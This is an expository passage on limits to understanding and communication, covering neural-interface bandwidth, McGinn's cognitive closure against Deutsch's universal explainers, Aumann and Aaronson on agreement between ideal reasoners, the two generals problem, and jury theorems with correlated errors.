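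The gains from decoding brain activity should level off past the speed of natural speech if the brain takes time to form each intention. Reading more of the brain's activity doesn't remove this limit, because much of that activity isn't something the person wants to say. A word may be active because the person is reading it, considering it or trying not to say it. Jiang argues that decoded activity becomes communication only when the person selects it and accepts it as their own.

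Someone who reads each sentence before letting the computer send it can't go faster than they read, which is about 20 to 45 bits a second. If they skipped the check, some of the messages would be the computer's guesses. Good prediction can still save effort, because a person who confirms a suggested sentence doesn't have to spell it out.

All of this assumes that the brain has no hidden stream of finished thoughts that runs faster than speech or movement. The Rubik's cube record is some evidence against such a stream, because Cherry took in information from the cube about as slowly as a typist produces it. But he was looking at something new, and existing measurements all come from people using their natural senses and bodies. Jiang accepts that the speed of any hidden stream is an open question. An implant could help answer it. If people could reliably confirm decoded thoughts at, say, 200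 bits a second, that would show that the mouth and hands had been the bottleneck. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that neural engineering may never get past the limit. His prediction is only a reasonable guess, since he added that nobody really knows why the limit exists.

Sending skills into the brain is harder still. A pianist's ability depends on the size and strength of their hands, what they feel and hear as they play, and years of correcting mistakes. A copy of one pianist's brain activity wouldn't work with another person's hands. Jiang thinks implants might speed up practice by giving better feedback, but wouldn't replace it. Facts and concepts don't depend on the body in the same way, and Jiang leaves open whether an implant could write them directly into memory.

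## Whether some truths are closed to human understanding

A faster brain or a better link to a computer would let people learn more in a lifetime, but they might never understand some ideas, however much time they had. Several philosophers believe that the human mind, like a rat's, is built in a way that prevents it from grasping certain truths. The physicist David Deutsch believes that people can understand anything that any other being can, and that a superior being could surpass them only in speed or memory.

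### McGinn's argument about the brain and consciousness

The philosopher Colin McGinn made the best-known case for such a limit in 1989. McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?*, asked how the activity of nerve cells produces conscious experience, and answered that people will never know. He calls a kind of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of it. His argument has eight steps:

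1. Minds are products of biology, and each kind has its own ways of forming concepts.
2. A monkey may therefore grasp things that a rat cannot, and people can grasp things that a monkey cannot, such as what an electron is.
3. Human minds are also of one particular kind, so nothing guarantees that they can grasp every true theory.
4. Some natural property of the brain explains how it produces consciousness, because otherwise consciousness would be a miracle.
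5. People can't find this property by looking inward, because introspection reveals experiences but not how they depend on the brain.
6. They can't find it by looking at brains, because the senses present objects in space, and no arrangement of objects in space would explain an experience.
7. They can't infer it from what they see in brains either, because physical observations only ever call for physical explanations.
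8. The property is therefore closed to people.

If McGinn is right, the limit comes from the design of the human mind, much as the colour-blind quiz contestant's limit came from the design of their eyes. He thinks even much larger frontal lobes wouldn't help our descendants if they still formed concepts from perception and introspection. The missing theory might be simple, since consciousness appeared early in evolution, long before language. He leaves open whether some very different mind could understand it, perhaps one that thought about brains and experiences the way people think about numbers.

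The first three steps are easy to accept, but they only make closure possible. The seventh is the weakest. A scientist who stimulates someone's brain and asks what they see has two kinds of data, the brain activity and the person's report. Explaining why the two go together might require a concept that neither would call for alone. McGinn replies that concepts drawn from one side can never explain how it connects to the other. But he would have to show this for every concept people might ever form, and his main evidence is that nobody can imagine one that would work. Arias Domínguez (2019) notes in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta* that McGinn himself acknowledges that the thesis expresses an intuition rather than a proper argument.

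### Bats and checkers

McGinn also uses the philosopher Thomas Nagel's example of bats, which find their way by listening to the echoes of their own calls. People lack this sense and can't conceive of what it is like to have it. A complete theory of consciousness would have to explain the bat's experience too. McGinn argues that nobody could understand that part of the theory without a concept of the experience, so even a theory that explained human consciousness would leave the bat's experience unexplained.

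In *Limits of Intelligence* (2025), McGinn returns to the example and claims that no amount of clever thinking can reveal what it is like to be a bat, although people can in principle learn everything about a bat's brain. Someone who acquired the bat's sense would know at once. The obstacle is therefore the missing sense rather than a lack of cleverness, but it is less clear that people are missing a truth. The philosopher David Lewis argued that knowing what an experience is like consists of abilities, such as recognising and imagining it, rather than knowledge of an extra fact. On his view, a person might know every truth about echolocation and still be unable to imagine the experience.

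The 2025 note also contains a different argument for an upper limit. McGinn compares reality to checkers, in which nobody can improve forever because there is only so much to know. He thinks intelligence must likewise run out of things to understand, and speculates that humans are about nine-tenths of the way there. He suspects that even beings as far above us as we are above an amoeba wouldn't be much better than people at arithmetic or chess.

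McGinn is right that skill at checkers has a maximum, but chess programs already beat every human champion. Knowing the rules is also different from using them well. The basic rules of logic fit on a page, yet mathematicians never run out of theorems to prove with them. McGinn gives no reason to think the rest of reality is more like checkers than like mathematics.

### Problems, mysteries and unthinkable thoughts

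McGinn built on the work of the linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Chomsky divides unanswered questions into problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they are not. *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) reports that Chomsky calls the existence of such limits a "truism" for anyone who accepts modern biology. He also suggests that the abilities that help people with some mental tasks may hinder them in others. McGinn applies this idea to consciousness and wonders whether our talent for understanding matter in motion prevents us from understanding experience.

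In Fodor's version, which doesn't depend on evolution, every finite mind has some structure of its own that restricts what it can represent, so there are bound to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". By this reasoning, aliens and thinking machines would also be unable to think some thoughts, though perhaps not the same ones as us.

But a mind can have a fixed structure without having a narrow range. An adding machine can only add, while a general-purpose computer, which also has a fixed design, can run any program that fits in its memory. Boudry and his co-authors suggest that animals may be like adding machines and people like computers. Chomsky and Fodor need a reason to think that the human mind is more like the adding machine, and its being finite and evolved isn't enough.

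### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch set out the opposite view in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. The online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes his reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality might be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. If Rees means that brains lack speed or memory, Deutsch replies, people can use computers, as they have long used pencil and paper. If Rees means that some truths would remain out of reach even with computers, Deutsch takes him to be claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which Deutsch considers no better than believing in the supernatural.

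His case rests on these premises:

1. A universal computer can run any program, given enough time and memory, and can simulate any physical object, including a brain.
2. Human brains are universal in this sense, at least with the help of tools.
3. A mind is a program, so whatever a superior mind does when it understands something is within the range of a universal computer.
4. People can make up for any lack of speed or memory with machines.
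5. Everything in the world has an explanation, and people can go on creating explanations without limit.

David Deutsch concludes that people are "universal explainers". In his view, an alien might understand in a second something that takes humans a century, but it couldn't understand anything that humans never could.

Deutsch regards the first premise as a claim about physics. In an interview with Naval (2024), *The Deutsch Files II*, he said that visitors from Alpha Centauri could have faster computers with more memory than ours, but those computers could not compute anything ours can't unless quantum theory is wrong. He accepts the third premise without qualification and, in Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, describes himself as a computer program. Many people would dispute that, but even someone who grants it can doubt the conclusion.

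One reason for doubt is that an explanation can exist that humans cannot understand. McGinn insists that consciousness has an ordinary scientific explanation, so Deutsch's comparison with the supernatural doesn't work against him. In *Too hard for our kind of mind*, a London Review of Books review of McGinn's papers, Fodor gave Deutsch some support by arguing that the only substantive notion of explanation we have is explanation for us. He asked how consciousness having no explanation differs from its having one that only God can understand. Rats illustrate the difference, because they will never understand why poison kills them, yet the explanation exists and people can use it to design a stronger poison.

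Barnum (2012), in a review also titled *The Beginning of Infinity*, found many of the book's arguments persuasive but its conclusions often sweeping. Deutsch is more tentative about how universal computing leads to universal understanding. He writes that we have little explanation of what makes someone a general explainer, and calls it a guess that every true AI would be one.

### Following the steps without understanding

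The larger difficulty for Deutsch is that a person can carry out a calculation without understanding what it is about. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook for handling Chinese characters. He follows the rules and sends out sensible answers to questions in Chinese without understanding a word of them.

One reader in the discussion of Deutsch's book gives an everyday example. He says that as a small child he could have learned each step of the logic that computers use, but he would have had no idea why he was doing it or how it related to anything else. If he had forgotten a step, he couldn't have worked it out again and might not even have noticed it was missing. These are useful tests of understanding, because someone who understands a method can usually repair it, spot mistakes and adapt it to a new case.

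Suppose an alien physicist understands how brains produce consciousness, and a clerk with enough time simulates the alien's brain on paper. If a mind is a program, the simulated alien understands the theory, though the clerk still doesn't. He could ask the alien to explain it, but McGinn and Deutsch disagree about whether any explanation would ever make sense to him. The simulation shows that humans can produce everything the alien would write down, including correct predictions, but it doesn't show that they can understand the theory.

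Speed and memory also matter more than Deutsch allows. The proof that checkers is a draw involved about 10¹⁴ positions, and a person who checked one every second without a break would need about 3 million years. Each step is easy, so people could follow the proof in principle, but no one could read it all. People know that the result is true and why the method is reliable, but no one can grasp the whole reason for the draw the way an adult can for tic-tac-toe. There may be no shorter explanation to find.

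Another reader in the same discussion concludes that a large enough difference in quantity is a difference in kind. A third replies that people can always build more memory when they need it. This is true of storage, but a person can read what is stored at no more than a few dozen bits a second, and can think about only a little of it at once. Deutsch has a strong case that humanity could eventually understand any result a computer could produce, but a much weaker one that a single person could understand them all.

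### Chimpanzees, and questions nobody can ask

Most people who believe some truths are closed to human understanding argue by analogy with animals. Wait But Why's *Is there a ceiling on what our brains can understand?* imagines chimpanzees that live for a million years, spend all of it with the best human teachers, and still never learn enough quantum mechanics to build a particle accelerator. Humans and chimpanzees are closely related, so it would be surprising if evolution had removed every such limit from humans in the last few million years.

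The comparison may fail because chimpanzees can't ask what quantum mechanics is. People can state a question, write it down, and return to it with new methods. That ability may have changed what they can learn as completely as programmability changed what calculating machines could do, and a small change in design is sometimes enough to produce such a shift. In a conversation with Sam Harris excerpted by Quotewise, Deutsch goes further and suggests that even a chimpanzee's brain may be good enough to create knowledge as people do, if surgery on a tiny scale could implant the ideas it needs. Nobody has come close to testing this suggestion.

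But a mind may be able to ask a question that it can't answer. McGinn describes a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives. It could notice that a gas in a sealed container presses harder when heated, and wonder why, but it could never explain this because it could never think of atoms. He suspects that humans are in this position with consciousness.

His example also points to a problem with treating puzzlement as evidence that a truth is closed to us. If some truths are to us as electrons are to a rat, we have never wondered about them, so they don't puzzle us. Deep puzzlement over a question shows only that people have noticed it, not whether they will ever answer it.

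### A true theory that nobody finds intuitive

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, accuse McGinn of confusing two meanings of "understand". People understand part of the world in one sense when they have an accurate theory of it. They understand the theory in another sense when it makes intuitive sense to them. The two can come apart in either direction:

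| Can people find the true theory? | Can they find a theory that makes intuitive sense? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes, the true one | The Earth going round the Sun |
| Yes | No | A particle in two places at once, perhaps |
| No | Yes, but a false one | A simple, wrong theory of consciousness, if McGinn is right |
| No | No | The true theory of consciousness, if McGinn is right |

People can describe a tesseract, the four-dimensional version of a cube, but probably can't picture one. Each corner of a cube has three coordinates, each 0 or 1, which gives 2³ = 8 corners. Each corner of a tesseract has four coordinates, which gives 2⁴ = 16 corners. Four edges meet at each corner and each edge joins two corners, so there are 16 × 4/2 = 32 edges. Anyone can check these counts without picturing the shape.

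Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn's evidence concerns only the second kind of understanding. In his 1993 book, McGinn describes how the head "spins in theoretical disarray" when people think about the mind and the brain. But quantum theory has a similar effect on physicists, who still use it to make extremely accurate predictions. In a 1991 review, the philosopher Daniel Dennett similarly objected that anyone who claims to know the outer limits of our powers should at least look at the concepts new science has made available, and McGinn hardly mentions research on the brain.

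The criticism defeats any argument based on bewilderment alone. It is weaker against McGinn's 1989 paper, in which he also tries to show that no method of forming concepts could lead to the right theory. And a theory that people could use but never make sense of would only partly vindicate the optimists. It would satisfy a scientist who wants reliable predictions, but one who wants to know why brains are conscious might feel no better off.

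### Help from writing, instruments and other people

Intuition can improve with practice, though. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis point out that the ideas that the Earth moves and that invisible organisms can kill people once seemed as absurd as quantum theory does now. Physicists who have worked with quantum theory for years can often sense that an answer is wrong before they find the mistake. They also build new comparisons on old ones. Newton explained a planet's orbit by imagining a cannonball fired from a mountain, and Ernest Rutherford later used the orbits of planets to explain the atom.

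People also rarely think with their brains alone. Instruments turn ultraviolet light and ultrasound into signals people can see or hear. Writing stores more than anyone could remember, mathematics makes long chains of reasoning manageable, and other people know things that one person doesn't. Perhaps no single scientist understands every detail of the 2012 discovery of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, but a large group together does.

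Boudry and colleagues illustrate how easily one can underestimate such help by imagining alien scientists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens might have reported that human brains had evolved to deal with slow, medium-sized objects in weak gravity, and so could never understand curved space-time. They would have been wrong, although the human brain has changed little since then. If there is a limit, Boudry and colleagues expect each advance to take more effort than the last, without any becoming impossible.

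Boudry and colleagues also say that anyone who calls something a permanent mystery must show that no possible combination of tools, including tools nobody has invented, would bring us closer to an answer. This is a fair demand to make of McGinn, who claims certainty about one particular question. But nobody could ever survey all possible tools, so failing to meet the demand doesn't show that humans can understand everything. Boudry and colleagues accept this, and say that we can't completely rule out an abrupt end to human inquiry.

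### What would count as evidence

The best evidence for closure would be a detailed account of concept formation that correctly predicted which ideas people would fail to learn. McGinn later proposed something of the kind, suggesting that people understand things only by breaking them into parts that interact according to laws, and that consciousness can't be understood this way. Boudry and colleagues reply that the proposal is speculative and has little connection with current research on the mind.

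Dennett thinks that trying to identify a question humans can't answer defeats itself, because stating the question precisely starts the inquiry that might answer it. That is often true, but not always. Turing precisely stated the problem of telling which programs will stop, then proved that no program can solve it in every case.

A more capable species or an AI would allow a more direct test. Suppose it used a theory to make correct predictions that no human could match, then spent generations trying to teach the theory to people. If no one learned it, that would be good evidence for closure, though poor teaching could produce the same result. The theory would not be closed to humans if people did learn it. Similarly, a successful theory of consciousness would refute McGinn's main example, but other truths might still be closed to us.

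The history of science is weaker evidence than either side tends to assume. In his review, Fodor noted that pessimists can point to a long record of failure to explain consciousness, while optimists can reply that other problems that looked hopeless were solved once somebody had a good idea. The record of success also includes only questions people were able to answer. Suppose there are 1,000 questions, 100 of them closed to humans, and people have answered 500. All 500 come from the 900 that are open, so the record looks exactly as it would if none were closed. The difference could appear only after people had answered all 900 and made no further progress, and even then they couldn't tell whether the last 100 were closed or just very hard.

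## Two reasoners who exchange messages until they agree

People can get past some of the limits of a single mind by talking to each other. When two people discuss a question, the best estimate they can hope for is the one that someone with all their combined information would make. They could reach it by telling each other everything they know, but that might take years. Ideal reasoners can agree after a much shorter conversation, though the estimate they agree on may be far from the best.

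### Why ideal reasoners can't agree to disagree

A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Two people have a common prior if they would give the same probability to everything when they had the same information. Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two people have a common prior and their estimates of how likely something is are common knowledge, then their estimates are equal. The theorem also assumes that both follow the rules of probability exactly, and if they learn each other's estimates by talking, they have to be honest and trust each other.

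To see why it holds, suppose that Alice puts the chance of rain at 70% and Bob puts it at 40%, and that both figures are common knowledge. A third person, Charlie, has the same prior as they do and knows only what is common knowledge between them. Charlie doesn't know what evidence Alice has, but he knows that it leads her to 70%. His estimate is an average over all the evidence she might have, and every case gives 70%, so his estimate must be 70%. The same reasoning about Bob gives 40%. Charlie can have only one estimate, so Alice's and Bob's estimates must be equal.

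### A conversation in four announcements

Two people can know each other's estimates and still disagree, if the estimates are not common knowledge. In a numerical version of Aumann's four-state example, someone picks a number from 1 to 4 at random and asks how likely it is to be 1 or 4. Alice learns only whether the number is in the lower half (1 or 2) or the upper half (3 or 4). Bob learns only whether it is 4.

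Suppose the number is 1. Alice knows it is 1 or 2, so her estimate is 1/2. Bob knows it is 1, 2 or 3, so his is 1/3. Each can work out the other's estimate. But Bob thinks the number might be 3, and in that case Alice would not know whether his estimate was 1/3 or 1. They now take turns to announce their estimates:

1. Alice announces 1/2. Bob learns nothing, because her estimate would be 1/2 for any number.
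2. Bob announces 1/3, so Alice knows that the number isn't 4. She knew that already, but she wouldn't have known it if the number were 3.
3. Alice announces 1/2 again. If the number were 3, she would now know it and announce 0, so Bob can rule out 3.
4. Bob now knows that the number is 1 or 2, and announces 1/2.

Bob changes his estimate because Alice doesn't change hers. The economists Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved in *We Can't Disagree Forever* that such exchanges always end in agreement if each person could have received only a finite number of different pieces of information. But agreement can be slow, since for any number n, they can construct a case in which both people repeat their conflicting estimates for n − 1 steps and then agree at step n.

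### Agreeing without finding the answer

Suppose Alice and Bob each toss a fair coin, see only their own result, and estimate the probability that the two results match. Alice's estimate is 1/2 whether she sees heads or tails, and so is Bob's. They agree at once, and repeating their estimates will never tell them anything more. Yet if each sent one bit saying which side they saw, both would know whether the results match.

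Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that an agreed estimate can differ in this way from the one the pair would reach by pooling their information. They also showed that a prior chosen at random has zero probability of producing such a case. For example, if Bob's coin instead lands heads 52% of the time, Alice's estimate of a match is 52% if she sees heads and 48% if she sees tails. Bob can then tell from her estimate what she saw, so he knows whether the coins match.

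But this works only if people announce exact estimates. If Alice rounded hers to the nearest 10%, she would announce 50% in both cases. If she might have any of a million pieces of evidence, she would need about 20 bits to announce an estimate precise enough to distinguish them all. With short messages, agreement on a poor estimate may not be rare.

### How long the conversation takes

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2005), in *The Complexity of Agreement*, began with the conjecture that honest, rational people might disagree because reaching agreement takes too long. He proved nearly the opposite. Two ideal reasoners with a common prior who take turns announcing their estimates will, with probability at least 1 − δ, agree to within ε after at most

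1/(δε²)

messages, however much each of them knows.

The proof tracks the square of an estimate, averaged over everything that might be true. Suppose Bob's estimate is 0.5 and Alice's next message will move it to 0.3 or 0.7 with equal probability. The square is 0.25 now and will be 0.09 or 0.49, which average 0.29. The increase, 0.04, is the square of 0.2, the amount his estimate moves. As long as their estimates differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message adds more than δε² to the average. Since no estimate exceeds 1, the average can't exceed 1 either, so this can continue for at most 1/(δε²) messages.

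An exact estimate could have endless digits, but Aaronson showed that short messages are enough and that the total is on the order of 1/ε² bits for any fixed δ. For an ε of 0.05, this is 400 bits, or half a minute of ordinary conversation at 13 bits a second, but that figure leaves out δ and the constants. To guarantee a 95% chance of agreeing to within 0.05, one of his protocols needs up to 16,000 messages of 13 bits each. That would take about four and a half hours, which is still very short for two people who might each have a lifetime of knowledge.

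A better protocol could reach agreement in far fewer messages. Aaronson describes a case in which taking turns to announce estimates needs almost 1/ε² messages, because each message settles one disagreement and creates another. A protocol that deliberately adds noise to the messages needs only two in the same case. The best lower bound he proved for all protocols grows only as log(1/ε), and he left open whether any case needs many more bits than that.

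### What it takes to work out the next message

The messages are short, but working out what to send can be extremely hard. To interpret Bob's estimate, Alice has to consider everything he might know, what he would have concluded from her last message in each case, what he thinks she might know, and so on.

Aaronson's solution uses random samples. Alice imagines a number of things Bob might know, then for each of those a number of things he might think she knows, and so on, with one layer for every message in the conversation. The work doesn't grow with the number of possible states, as long as drawing one sample doesn't get slower. But it grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶). When ε and δ are both 1/2, Aaronson estimates more than 2^36,864 samples and other basic steps, or about 10^11,097. Lloyd's limit for all the matter in the observable universe is 10¹²⁰ operations.

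Two people who always answered 0.5 would agree just as well without any work. Aaronson excludes this by requiring that even a referee with unlimited computing power could hardly tell the pair's conversation from one between ideal reasoners. He admits that his procedure isn't practical and expects others can improve it. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) instead replaces ideal reasoning with weaker conditions that programs can meet in a reasonable time. If the reasoners are ideal and share a prior, its protocols give guarantees like Aaronson's. So Aaronson's procedure needs enormous computation because it imitates ideal reasoners closely, and people or machines may be able to agree without doing that.

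### When only the data will do

In 1979 the computer scientist Andrew Yao introduced communication complexity, the number of bits that people with different data must exchange to answer a question about the combined data. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a list of customer numbers between 1 and a billion and want to know whether any number is on both lists. Alice could send one bit for each possible number, 1 if it is on her list and 0 if it isn't. Sending a billion bits would take about 300 days even at 39 bits a second, the higher estimate for speech.

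No method that is always right can do better in the worst case. Consider the cases where Bob's list contains exactly the numbers missing from Alice's, so that the lists share nothing. With n possible numbers, there are 2ⁿ such cases. Suppose two of them led to the same conversation. If Alice had her list from the first case and Bob his from the second, they would still send the same messages and conclude that the lists share nothing. The same would happen with Alice's second list and Bob's first. But in at least one of these mixed cases the lists do share a number, so the method would be wrong. All 2ⁿ cases therefore need different conversations, and at least one must be n bits or longer.

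Allowing a small chance of error doesn't help much with this question, because the number of bits still has to grow in proportion to n. It helps much more with checking whether the two lists are identical. Alice and Bob can agree beforehand on a random selection of about half the possible numbers, and each can count how many of those are on their own list. If the lists differ, there is a 50% chance that one count is odd and the other is even. With 20 random selections, Alice needs to send only 20 bits, one for whether each of her counts is odd or even, and the chance of missing a difference is less than one in a million.

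Aaronson's theorem also applies to the shared customer. If Alice and Bob are ideal reasoners, they will probably agree within hours that the chance they share a customer is, say, about 60%. Finding out whether they do may take most of a year. Agreement is faster because their estimates only have to be close to each other, and Aaronson stresses that they don't have to be close to the truth. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists when the agreed estimate is approximately correct as a question his work leaves open.

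Reaching agreement can also take more communication than the task requires. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) considers people who advise a decision-maker by repeatedly announcing which action each expects to be best. On some tasks that need very little communication, they exchange an arbitrarily large number of bits before they agree.

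### Two generals and an unreliable messenger

Aaronson's protocols assume that every message arrives. Aumann's theorem needs common knowledge, which is a stronger condition than it seems. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, illustrate it with a puzzle about muddy children. In the simplest case, Ann and Ben both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already knew. He asks each child whether they can prove that their own forehead is muddy, and both say no. Ann now reasons that if her forehead were clean, Ben would have seen no mud and said yes, so she must be muddy. Ben reasons the same way, and when their father asks again, both say yes. If he had told each child privately, neither could have worked it out.

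A public announcement creates common knowledge because everyone sees everyone else hear it. Messages that might get lost can't do this. Suppose two generals camp on opposite hills and will win only if they attack together. General A sends a messenger to propose an attack at dawn, but won't attack without knowing the message arrived. General B sends the messenger back to confirm, but won't attack without knowing the confirmation arrived. Each delivered message adds one level of knowledge about the other's knowledge, and the generals would need infinitely many levels.

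Halpern and Moses prove that no plan can guarantee a joint attack. Suppose some plan worked after a certain number of delivered messages. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals always attack together, the other general must attack even if it doesn't arrive. The last message is therefore unnecessary, and the plan works with one fewer. Repeating the argument removes every message, but without any messages, General B doesn't know about the attack. More generally, Halpern and Moses prove that communication cannot create common knowledge if messages may fail to arrive.

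The generals can achieve slightly weaker goals. If each messenger has an independent 90% chance of getting through, General A can send ten with the same order and attack without waiting for a reply, and the chance of attacking alone is one in ten billion. More messengers reduce the risk further but never to zero. If messages always arrive within an hour, General A can attack on sending the order and General B on receiving it, and the attacks will start at most an hour apart. Halpern and Moses define weaker forms of common knowledge for actions that happen within a fixed time of each other, or that everyone performs eventually. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) offers another definition for situations that change over time and where traditional common knowledge never arises.

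The impossibility is absolute, but it matters very little when a tiny risk or a short delay is acceptable. Ideal reasoners also don't need common knowledge to agree in Aaronson's sense, which requires only that their estimates are probably close.

### Many people and many topics

The computer scientist Aran Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, extends the theory to N people or AI systems that have to agree on M topics. His aim is to find out how hard it is to get AI systems to share human values. He proves that in the worst case, any protocol needs at least on the order of

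MN² log(1/ε)

bits, even if everyone is an ideal reasoner. For 100 people, 1,000 topics and an ε of 0.05, this comes to about 43 million bits before constants. At 13 bits a second, each person would have to talk for about nine hours.

Nayebi concludes that "all human values" are too many to encode, so people will have to agree on a short list. The formula supports this only if the number of values is enormous, as it might be if every possible situation needed its own value. A reader of his online summary, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*, also objected that some bits take much less effort than others. The reader's example was 30 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that language models process), which contain about 10¹⁵ bits.

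Groups with a common prior can also avoid the growth with N². In a protocol by Aaronson, members can send all their messages through one coordinator. For a fixed ε and δ, the number of messages the protocol uses to make any two members likely to agree then grows only in proportion to N.

Nayebi's results matter most for people who don't share a prior. For a broad class of protocols, in which people first establish a common prior and each bit changes the probabilities only by a limited factor, his lower bound rises to

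MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)).

D is the number of possible states of the world, and ν measures how far apart the priors are. If the states differ in 30 yes-or-no facts, D is about a billion. With a ν of 0.1, the first term in the brackets is then about 100 million, while log(1/ε) is only about 4 for an ε of 0.05. Nayebi gives a protocol that still reaches agreement, but the length of the conversation now depends on the number of possible states, which Aaronson's theorem rules out for people with a common prior.

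### Why people go on disagreeing

Hardly anyone enters an argument with the expectations an ideal reasoner would have. In Aaronson's example, Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that someone will build useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice thinks it is 90%. If both are ideal reasoners with a common prior, Alice should expect Bob's estimate to be 90% on average after she tells him hers. His new estimate might be 85% or 95%, depending on what else he knows.

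One possible reason is that people have different priors. Suppose Alice believes a newspaper is right 80% of the time, and Bob believes it is right only 20% of the time. Both think a new drug has a 50% chance of working, and then the newspaper reports that it works. Alice goes up to 80% and Bob goes down to 20%, although they have read the same article and follow the same rules of probability.

The economist John Harsanyi argued that such differences must come from different information, since people with the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Alice and Bob, for example, may have read different articles. Aaronson extends this idea to the influence of friends, teachers and genes, and asks how much anyone should trust an opinion they would not hold if their genes were different. This is a good reason for ideal reasoners to doubt their priors, but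 it doesn't give real people a common prior. Mailath and Samuelson, in *Learning under Diverse World Views* (2020), conclude from the theorem that different information alone can't explain lasting disagreement, so they study people who see the world through different models.

The other assumptions fail too. People argue to win, hide what they think and suspect others of doing the same. In a survey that Aaronson cites, 94% of professors considered themselves better than their average colleague. Aumann adds that even people who respect each other may suspect each other of systematic mistakes in judging evidence. He also reports the psychologist Amos Tversky's suggestion that people may disregard information that is unpleasant or doesn't fit their existing beliefs.

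Even honest people with the same prior can rarely work out the evidence behind another person's estimate. Aumann uses the example of a coin that could have any bias, with each bias equally likely. Someone who has seen one head and someone who has seen three heads and a tail should both put the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, though the second person has much better evidence. Suppose Alice has seen three heads and a tail, and Bob has seen one tail, so his estimate is 1/3. Averaging their estimates gives 1/2, but if they tell each other what they saw, they get 4/7, the best estimate from all five tosses. Describing the tosses takes only a few more words than stating the estimates, and neither of them has to guess what the other knows.

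## Crowds, committees and teams of AI agents: whether more members help

Alice and Bob can combine their coin tosses perfectly because each can tell the other exactly what they saw. Larger groups usually vote or average their members' estimates. This takes little communication, but it throws away most of what the members know. Even so, a large group of mediocre judges can be right almost every time if their mistakes are unrelated. If they tend to make the same mistakes, extra members soon stop helping and can make the group worse.

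### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet worked out how often a majority vote gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question. Suppose each member of a committee is right 60% of the time. The majority of a three-member committee is right if all three members are right (0.6³ = 0.216) or exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), a total probability of about 65%. With 11 members the probability is 75%, and with 101 it is 98%. It approaches 100% as the committee grows but never reaches it.

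The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that this result depends on assumptions about competence and independence. Each member must be right more than half the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of 101 members is right just 2% of the time. The members' mistakes must also be independent, so that learning that one member is wrong doesn't change the probability that the others are.

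Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* (2016) that these two conditions are hard to satisfy together. Jurors at the same trial see the same evidence, so if it misleads one of them, it probably misleads others. To make their mistakes independent, we can consider only trials with the same evidence. But if that evidence is misleading, most jurors are likely to be wrong, and the competence condition fails.

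For example, suppose the evidence is sound in 90% of trials and misleading in the other 10%. Each juror is right 65% of the time when the evidence is sound and 35% of the time when it is misleading, or 62% of the time overall. A huge jury is right in almost every trial with sound evidence and wrong in almost every trial with misleading evidence, so its accuracy approaches 90% and never exceeds it. This example fits the position of Dietrich and Spiekermann, who reject the conclusion that huge groups are infallible but defend the weaker claim that larger groups are more reliable.

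### When members make the same mistakes

Correlated errors also limit what a group can gain by averaging. Suppose n judges estimate the weight of an ox. Each judge's error has variance σ², and any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the sum of the errors is made up of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

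σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

The second term shrinks towards zero as the group grows, but the first stays the same. The table shows what happens if each judge is typically wrong by 10 kg.

| Judges | Typical error if ρ = 0 | Typical error if ρ = 0.2 | Independent judges who would do as well as the group with ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 kg | 10 kg | 1 |
| 5 | 4.5 kg | 6.0 kg | 2.8 |
| 20 | 2.2 kg | 4.9 kg | 4.2 |
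| 100 | 1.0 kg | 4.6 kg | 4.8 |
| No limit | 0 | 4.5 kg | 5 |

With a correlation of 0.2, even an infinite crowd is only as accurate as five independent judges. The limit is 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, which gives 20 judges for a correlation of 0.05 and two for 0.5. Making the judges less alike can therefore reduce error more than adding judges. Twenty judges with a correlation of 0.1 have a typical error of 3.8 kg, which is lower than any number of judges with a correlation of 0.2 can achieve.

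*When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* describes a simulated group in which everyone checks the same clues in the same order. They all reach the same decision, so 100 members do no better than one. When members check the clues in random order, larger groups are more accurate.

The formula leaves out any bias the judges share. If they all tend to guess 5 kg too low, the average will be about 5 kg too low however many judges there are. Slides from the Santa Fe Institute (2017) divide a crowd's error into bias, variance, covariance and irreducible error. Adding members reduces only the variance.

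### Why a middling size can be best

Kao and Couzin (2014), in *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes*, found that extra members can make a group less accurate, which never happened in those examples. In their model, animals choose between two options, such as two feeding sites, by majority vote. Each animal votes according to one of two cues. The first is the same for every animal, like a landmark they can all see. Each animal perceives the second independently, like a faint smell.

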